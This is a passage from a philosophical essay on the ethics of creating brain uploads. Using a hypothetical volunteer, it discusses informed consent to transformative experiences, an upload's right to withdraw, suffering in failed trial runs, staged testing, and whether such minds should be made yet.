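Even if nobody may force an upload to work, letting it go wherever it liked might be dangerous. It might have learned how to make a virus more lethal, for instance. *3. Uploading* also warns that uploads would have ordinary human faults along with the ability to think faster and copy themselves. A project could cite these dangers as a reason to limit the upload's freedom, but they are not a reason to make it work.

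In medical infection trials, quitting the study is separate from leaving the unit. Researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, who often live in a closed unit during the trial. A volunteer can quit the study and refuse further tests. If she is still infectious, doctors may ask her to stay until she isn't, and public health law may allow the authorities to keep her isolated, but the researchers' wish for complete results doesn't justify keeping her there. While she stays, she can read, phone her family and ignore the researchers.

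An upload in a similar position could withdraw on day 40 and still have to accept limits on where it ran, whom it contacted and whether it copied itself. The project would have to show an independent body that the danger was real and that milder limits wouldn't be enough. It could not count the upload's knowledge of the project's misconduct as a danger, because reporting mistreatment doesn't harm others the way spreading an infection does.

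The comparison is weaker if the danger has no obvious end. A volunteer usually recovers within days or weeks, but an upload that knows how to make a weapon may know it for as long as it exists. Erasing the knowledge would be another reset, so the upload would have to agree to it. If it refused, the independent body would need to review the limits regularly and lift them once the knowledge had become harmless or public. The body would also have to allow for the upload's speed, because at 100 times normal speed a two-week quarantine would last nearly four years for the upload. The upload should be able to spend those two weeks at normal speed or paused.

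The project should pay for the upload's keep during this time, as it would for an infected volunteer's, because it created the danger. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that even AI systems with dangerous goals may deserve compensation for restrictions that developers place on them for public safety. They think the case is strongest once the danger has passed, and that saving such systems would make it possible to compensate them later. An upload that had done nothing wrong would have at least as strong a claim, and it should not have to wait in storage to be compensated. While the restrictions lasted, it could have company, books and a decent virtual home without having to do any more work.

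## Whether anyone can consent when the consequences are poorly understood

A right to leave protects an upload that knows it wants to leave and can say so, but does little for one that wakes too confused or distressed to ask for anything. Nobody has run an upload, so nobody can tell Ines how likely that is. Some philosophers doubt that a person can give informed consent to something so poorly understood.

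### Risks, unknown odds and unknown experiences

Some of the risks Ines faces are ordinary. If technicians had scanned 50,000 living people and five had suffered seizures, they could tell her that the chance was about 1 in 10,000. She would know what a seizure is and how often the scan causes one, so she could weigh that risk as she would the risk of an operation.

Ines knows what other dangers involve, but nobody knows how likely they are. Her upload might wake without its memories of her twenties, or become depressed in its second year. She can picture both because people do lose memories and become depressed. But an expert who put the chance of depression at 3% would be guessing, since there are no earlier uploads to count.

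There may also be outcomes she can't picture. The model might leave out some process that normally calms the brain after a fright, or receive signals from a virtual body that don't quite fit it. The result could be a feeling no human has ever had. The project can't describe such a feeling on a consent form or estimate how likely it is.

Better statistics would help with the first two problems but not with the third, unimaginable outcomes. The project can, however, limit how long those outcomes last. Someone who tries an unfamiliar drug at a low dose, with an antidote ready, doesn't know what she will feel, but she knows it will soon be over. Ines's uploads don't have that assurance, because her terms commit them to five years and give them no way to leave early.

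### Experiences that change the person choosing

The best-known account of the problem of unimaginable outcomes is the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience*. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, sets out Paul's two main ideas. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it changes the person's core values or preferences. Paul's most vivid example is an offer to become a vampire. A vegan who loves sunbathing can't imagine life as a vampire, and if she accepts, she will come to find vegetables and sunshine repugnant. A more ordinary example is having a first child.

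Paul argues that such choices defeat the usual way of making a decision:

1. To choose rationally, a person imagines living through each outcome and judges how good it would be for her.
2. She can't do this for an experience unlike anything she has known.
3. If the experience would also change her preferences, she doesn't know which preferences to judge it by.
4. So she can't choose by weighing the outcomes.

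Jacobs points out that ordinary medical uncertainty is different. A patient with a one in ten chance of nausea doesn't know whether she will be sick, but she can imagine it and decide whether the treatment is worth the risk.

Waking as an upload would probably be transformative in both ways. Unlike a new parent, though, the Ines who goes home never finds out what she has chosen.

A volunteer could reduce her ignorance before she consents. Much of the experience would be familiar, since people already know what it is like to take dull tests, live in a confined space and miss their friends. The project could ask every volunteer to spend a month alone in a small flat doing memory tests before signing. Some would drop out, and the rest would know more about tedium and loneliness. But a month is a poor guide to five years, and they still wouldn't know what it is like to run on a computer.

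### Why asking the upload afterwards doesn't settle it

The project might run one upload for five years and then ask it whether it was glad to have been made. If it said yes, the project could show its answer to the next volunteer.

Jacobs explains why this should reassure Ines less than it might seem. Vampires judge their lives by preferences that the bite gave them, so even if none regretted becoming one, a person would still have to decide whether she wanted a vampire's values. In the same way, an upload that has spent five years alone may have stopped caring about company. It could sincerely call its life good, even though Ines, who cares a great deal about her friends, would be horrified to end up like that.

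This could happen without anyone tampering with the upload. Isolation might change its values, as it sometimes changes a person's, or an error in the model might have dulled its feelings from the start. An upload that could not feel much distress would report little of it.

The upload's testimony is still valuable if the researchers ask the right questions. It can say whether it sleeps, how often it is in pain, which memories it has lost and how it spends its evenings. Ines could judge those facts by her own values. She would learn less from its opinion on whether being uploaded was worthwhile, because that depends on what it has come to care about.

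After a non-destructive scan, a psychologist could also give the upload and the woman at home the same questionnaire every year, since both had the same values on the day of the scan. If the upload's answers drifted much further than hers, its work or its model would be the likely cause. The comparison would show how far the upload had changed, but not which of them was right about its life. A complaint from the upload would still deserve attention, because a change in its values doesn't make its misery less real.

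### Villiger's defence of consent under ignorance

If nobody could consent to a transformative experience, doctors would have to stop offering some treatments that patients want. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, considers psychotherapy in which patients take a psychedelic drug. He agrees that someone who has never taken one can't imagine what it is like, but he rejects the reply that people consent to unimaginable things whenever they move to a new city or begin a relationship. Partners can reconsider because a relationship develops slowly, and someone who dislikes her new city can move back, but a single psychedelic session may change a patient in ways she can't easily reverse.

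Villiger nonetheless thinks that patients often know enough to consent. A depressed patient knows that she wants to escape her present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do so. She can therefore make a choice that fits her values even if she cannot imagine the session itself.

This argument would apply to a dying patient who wanted to be uploaded, if uploading were known to work, but not to Ines, who is healthy and has no bad situation to escape. Villiger can also cite promising results for psychedelics, mostly from early trials, while the project has no trial results to show her.

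He has also defended a more general position, which Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) describe in *Autonomy Under Ignorance* as the view that informed consent can remain valid even when nobody could reduce the patient's ignorance beforehand. On this view, a doctor who openly explains that nobody can know what the treatment will be like has withheld nothing. The patient may then accept the gap in her knowledge or refuse the treatment. Forbidding her to accept that gap would be paternalistic, and it would be odd to do so for the sake of her autonomy.

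Of the critics, Jacobs disagrees most clearly. He thinks informed consent has two functions: it prevents doctors from doing things to a patient without her authority, and it helps her choose what suits her values. He believes a well-prepared patient can give that authority despite her ignorance, but he doesn't think any amount of preparation can help her choose what suits her values when the treatment is transformative. In one trial, people who had smoked for decades and had tried to quit an average of seven times took psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, to help them stop. Many of those who succeeded later described quitting as one of the least important effects, even though it was what they had come for.

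Jacobs allows that people can agree to explore the unknown, as they do when they marry. But a clinician, unlike a spouse, has a professional duty of care to a vulnerable patient, and Jacobs thinks clinicians should not describe such an agreement as informed consent in the usual sense. Villiger and Jacobs could therefore approve the same treatment while disagreeing about what to call the patient's decision.

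A writer on a BMJ blog objects that the law requires much less than philosophers do. Doctors must disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives, and the patient must choose voluntarily, but nobody has to predict how she will change. The writer argues that if transformation undermined autonomy, hardly any major decision in life would be autonomous. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor (2025) distinguishes autonomy from consent, which people in this debate often treat as the same thing. He argues that ignorance doesn't make a decision less autonomous but can undermine consent, because consent requires more knowledge.

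It also matters whether Ines is ignorant or mistaken. *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* argues that error often undermines consent, but that "suspending ignorance", roughly not having made up one's mind, does not. If that is right, Ines may be in a better position to consent when she says "I have no idea what it will be like for them" than when she is sure they will enjoy it. The project should then focus more on correcting false confidence than on filling every gap in her knowledge.

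But these arguments all concern a patient who will live with the result of her own choice. If an upload is someone new, Ines would have no authority to accept unknown experiences on its behalf, even if Villiger is right about patients. His defence helps the project most if the upload is Ines, but in that case the upload can change its mind based on what it has learned.

### What trial participants understand

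The defence of consent under ignorance depends on the person understanding that nobody knows what will happen. Evidence from ordinary trials suggests that people often do not. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* cites a study by Schumacher and colleagues in which around 80% of people in trials of experimental cancer treatments did not understand that the benefit was uncertain and that taking part brought additional risks.

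The figure could be lower for a healthy volunteer like Ines, because cancer patients may have strong reasons to hope. It could also be higher, because most people have taken medicine before, while uploading is unfamiliar. If volunteers for a scan made a similar mistake at the same rate, four in five would have signed without understanding how little anyone knew.

Better explanations can help participants understand a trial, but they can't remove all the uncertainty about its risks. *Informed consent and risk communication challenges in antimicrobial clinical trials*, a literature review, found that experts often doubted whether participants could fully understand a trial. They blamed medical jargon, language barriers, and the fact that researchers run trials partly to discover unknown risks. If consent required complete knowledge of the risks, nobody could consent to a first trial.

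A project could set a more modest standard by having an independent interviewer ask Ines, before the scan, to explain the plan in her own words. She should be able to say that nobody knows whether the work will be bearable, and that the ten people who remember being her will find out, not the woman who goes home. If she says the scientists must have checked that it's bearable, the interviewer should stop the process, even if Ines has read the form carefully.

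### The brain implant that Rita Leggett wanted to keep

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had severe epilepsy from early childhood. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* describes how unpredictable seizures kept her from leading an ordinary life. She joined a trial of an implant from the company NeuroVista that monitored her brain and warned her when a seizure was likely. According to downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she lived happily with it for three years. In 2013 her neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money and the device would have to come out.

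According to a passage quoted on jmason.ie (2024), Leggett and her husband asked to remortgage their house to buy the implant, but they couldn't keep it. She was the last person in the trial to have hers removed, very much against her will.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss Leggett's case under the name Patient R. They worry about trials in which participants sign a form accepting that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends. If Leggett had signed such a form and understood it perfectly, Zhao and Lin would accept that her consent could have been valid when she gave it. They would deny that it settled whether surgeons could remove the device years later, after she had learned what life was like with it.

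They don't base this on transformation alone, because serious illness and childbirth also change people. An implant can become part of how its user acts. In one study they cite, a participant who controlled a robotic arm with her thoughts went from saying that she moved the robotic arm to saying "I moved my arm". Removing such a device is more like disabling part of the person than taking back a borrowed tool.

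Leggett wanted to keep her implant, whereas the upload on day 40 wants to stop. But both know from experience what their arrangement is like, and in both cases somebody wants to rely on a decision made before anyone could know. The closest parallel to removing the implant is the clause that puts Ines's uploads into storage after five years. An upload that had grown attached to its life might plead to keep running, as Leggett pleaded to keep her device, and it would lose far more than she did.

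Zhao and Lin want trials to treat leaving the research and giving up the implant as separate decisions, so that a participant could stop attending tests and still keep her device. They worry that payment systems favor removal. The Chinese province of Hubei lists a price of 3,139 yuan to remove an invasive implant, and without a similar provision for keeping one, removal may become the default. A project that budgeted for storing its uploads but not for running them after the study would create similar pressure to stop running them.

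Some of what went wrong for Leggett was foreseeable. Nobody could have told her how attached she would become to the device, but people know that young companies often run out of money. So although a project can't tell Ines what the uploads will feel, it can tell her who will look after them if the project goes bankrupt.

### Terms that leave the future open

Researchers can write a consent agreement in several ways when they don't know exactly what they will want to do. Under specific consent, the participant agrees to one described study, and researchers ask again before doing anything else. If a participant agreed only to memory tests, for example, researchers couldn't start experiments on grief. This protects uploads from some unexpected uses, but not from unexpected reactions to the memory tests.

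Biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research, often ask for broad consent instead. A donor might allow scientists to use her blood sample in any medical study that an ethics committee approves, including studies nobody has thought of yet. That can be reasonable, because the blood feels nothing and the main dangers to the donor are loss of privacy and research she would disapprove of. Broad consent to research on an upload would expose a sentient mind to whatever the committee allowed, and a committee used to judging research on blood samples might treat the upload as just another sample.

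A studio that has made a digital replica of an actor could use it in a scene she would have refused to play. A fair contract would describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, and the actor would have a lawyer or a union to negotiate it. If the studio later wanted to use the replica in an advertisement, it would have to ask her again.

Ines should have at least that much protection for her face, her voice and her private memories. But an actor is the right person to ask about every new use of a replica because the replica has no experiences, whereas an upload has experiences of its own. If researchers wanted to move the upload from memory tests to experiments on grief, asking Ines would protect her privacy, but it wouldn't protect the upload, which would feel the grief. A union that represented only scanned people could even bargain against the uploads, for example by accepting longer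 hours for them in return for higher fees for its members.

Renewed consent deals better with what the uploads learn. Zhao and Lin recommend that researchers regularly ask people with long-term implants whether they still agree, and that ethical review continue between those meetings. Researchers could ask an upload the same question after a day, a week and a month of its own time, and whenever they discovered a new danger. The project would need the upload's explicit agreement to continue, because if silence counted as a yes, an upload too depressed to answer would stay at work.

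If staff asked for consent frequently, the upload could start answering without thinking. Repeated requests to reconsider a refusal could also wear it down. A sensible rule would be to ask again after the upload agreed, because circumstances change, but not after it refused, unless it reopened the subject.

### Failed attempts

Only an upload that can answer can renew consent, and the project may have to run many faulty versions before it makes one. Linssen and Koene explain that the time needed to fit a brain model to the data rises steeply with the number of interacting variables, and that nobody knows in advance which settings will be good enough. Engineers would try some settings, run the model, and then adjust the settings.

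Suppose, for illustration, that the project needs 200 trial runs before it can start Ines's ten uploads, and each run has a 5% chance of producing a mind that suffers. The expected number of suffering minds is 200 × 0.05 = 10. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them produces a suffering mind is about 1 in 28,500. The minds that suffer in these trials would probably do so before anyone could ask any of Ines's uploads what it wanted.

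These figures change what Ines is agreeing to, because her terms mention only the ten finished uploads. If she thinks she may wake as any of the minds made from her scan, there are now 211 possibilities: herself, the ten uploads and 200 trial runs. On that view, she has about a 95% chance of waking in a trial run and nearly a 5% chance of waking in one that suffers.

The failures may not be independent. If they all came from a single fault in the scan, there might be a 5% chance that every run would suffer and a 95% chance that none would. The expected number of runs that suffer would still be ten out of 200, but researchers could spare the other 199 by checking the first run carefully before starting the rest. This check would help much less if faults arose separately, because a first run without suffering would be little evidence about the next.

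The project could promise to stop at the first sign of suffering. If failures were independent, it would then stop after about 20 runs on average, long before reaching 200. If its instruments detected only half the cases, it would on average stop after about 40 runs, and two minds would have suffered by then, one of them unnoticed. A project that continued after each failure would need a better reason than wanting to finish.

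The length of the runs matters too. Ten failures that each lasted one subjective minute would add up to ten minutes of suffering. If each lasted a week, they would add up to 70 days.

It is hard to see whose consent could cover these minds. The argument that Ines's consent extends to her uploads through psychological continuity is weakest for the minds whose creation most needs justifying. Damage severe enough to make a mind suffer may also destroy the memories and intentions that would link it to her. A proxy's consent would be no better, since most of the minds in failed runs gain nothing from being started. Unlike these minds, people in early drug trials choose the risks they take for the sake of later patients.

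*From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems in developing uploading. Engineers routinely compare several versions of a model and throw away all but the best. For medical uses, Koene's test of success includes cognitive ability and a preserved sense of self, so an emulation could fail because it wasn't enough like Ines, even if it was healthy and wanted to go on living.

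In the invented example, perhaps ten of the 200 trial runs produce people who suffer, and another 40 produce healthy people whose memories of Ines's life are badly wrong. The project has no use for those 40. Supporting them would cost $400,000 a year if each cost $10,000 a year to run at normal speed. Ending them to save the money would mean deciding whether a person should live by how closely she resembles Ines. A project that can't afford to support the healthy people it has no use for should not start the runs.

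### Testing in stages

Engineers could try to find the faults before anyone existed who could suffer from them, or while any suffering would be brief. At each stage, they could answer some questions about the next, as the table shows.

| Stage | What it could reveal | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated animals | Whether the method reproduces learning, sleep and reactions to injury | How a person would react to being an upload |
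| A human emulation under simulated anaesthesia | Whether its activity matches recordings from the volunteer's anaesthetised brain | How it would feel when awake |
| A few seconds awake | Seizures and obvious signs of pain or panic | Memory gaps and distress that builds slowly |
| A first conversation | Pain, confusion, missing memories and a wish to stop | Whether the upload could bear the work for long |
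| Days, then weeks, if the upload agrees | Boredom, loneliness and changes of mood | Effects that take years to appear |

Starting with animals doesn't avoid the ethical problem. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of living ones. If a researcher would give a living mouse a painkiller before cutting it, she should assume that the emulated mouse needs one too. If an emulated mouse guards an injured paw, and a simulated painkiller stops this as the real drug would in a living mouse, the model has probably captured something about how mice process pain, though this wouldn't prove that the emulation felt any.

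The animal stage has barely begun. Eon's virtual fly can't form long-term memories, so it can't show whether an emulation would cope with long confinement.

Simulated anaesthesia might let engineers find gross errors in a human model without waking it. They could compare its activity with recordings made while Ines was under a real anaesthetic. But a faulty model might respond abnormally to the simulated drug. It could be awake while lying still, as very occasionally happens to patients during surgery.

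Functional tests come later, and Linssen and Koene want legal and ethical standards to include a minimum set of them, comparing an emulation with the original person across many skills. An upload that failed to recognise the original person's brother would clearly have lost something. But they also note that the effects of some biological processes are very hard to detect in behaviour without specific tests. An upload might solve every puzzle as well as the original person but feel much worse while doing it.

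The first conversation would be the earliest chance to hear from the upload itself, and staff should treat agreement and refusal differently. *Contentment is not consent*, which concerns the confinement of disabled people, argues that an objection carries moral and legal force even when the person objecting lacks the mental capacity to give valid consent. So if a confused upload says "stop" in its first minute, staff should stop the test. A cheerful "carry on" would show that the upload probably isn't in agony, but it would not yet have authorised the five years.

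Some uploads might be unable to speak if the part of the model that produces speech failed while the rest worked. The project should provide more than one way to object, such as a hand movement or a button in the virtual room, and treat a lack of response as a reason to pause. It could also ask Ines some simple questions before her scan and later ask the uploads the same ones, so that staff would notice if an upload answered oddly.

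Even a long run of good results would leave much uncertainty about the risk. If the chance of suffering were 5% per run, sixty runs without suffering would still happen about one time in 22. Such a result would therefore be only fair evidence that the risk was below 5%, even assuming staff would have noticed every failure. If each run had lasted an hour, the results would also give no evidence about problems that begin in the second year.

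Stages help greatly because they divide every part of the change into smaller steps except waking up. Villiger's distinction between gradual and sudden changes applies here. An upload that has lived through a good week knows something about the next one and can decide whether to go on.

### Whether such minds should be made yet

Chomanski describes arguments by Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers that researchers trying to build conscious minds might accidentally cause suffering on an enormous scale. Engineers make mistakes. They may also be unable to tell when a system has become conscious or what its experiences are like, in which case they wouldn't know there was suffering to stop. Metzinger would ban research aimed at artificial consciousness, while Basl proposes milder precautions.

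Testing in stages relies on short runs, alarms and promises to stop, which all depend on somebody noticing when a mind is in distress. If staff can't recognise suffering in a system that doesn't speak or move normally, they could complete every stage without learning anything about the most important danger. They might then lengthen the runs because of misleadingly good results.

The main argument against a complete ban is that it could prevent researchers from learning how to recognise suffering. But some of that work doesn't require creating new minds. Doctors already need better ways to detect awareness and pain in patients who can't respond, and a patient who recovers can sometimes report what she felt. Methods that worked on such patients, and on living animals, would be the natural ones to try on emulations. Meanwhile, researchers could keep mapping brains and improving scans, since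 a stored map that nobody runs has no experiences.

Delay could also harm people. Some with brain diseases might die before emulation produced a treatment, and some who hoped to be uploaded would lose their chance. These losses are serious, but few of them count against delaying a project to get general labour from healthy volunteers. Sandberg is less restrictive than Metzinger. According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of his paper, he concludes that people who model brains urgently need to safeguard against software suffering, although many ethical questions remain open.

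The case for waiting is much stronger for Ines's uploads than for a model of a worm with 302 neurons. It would weaken if scientists could reliably detect pain in patients and animals that can't report it, if emulated animals behaved and responded to drugs as living ones do, and if an independent body had the money to care for every mind that went wrong. All three conditions could be met without anyone knowing what it is like to be an upload. Until they are met, a project that woke Ines's first trial upload would be relying on luck to avoid harming it.
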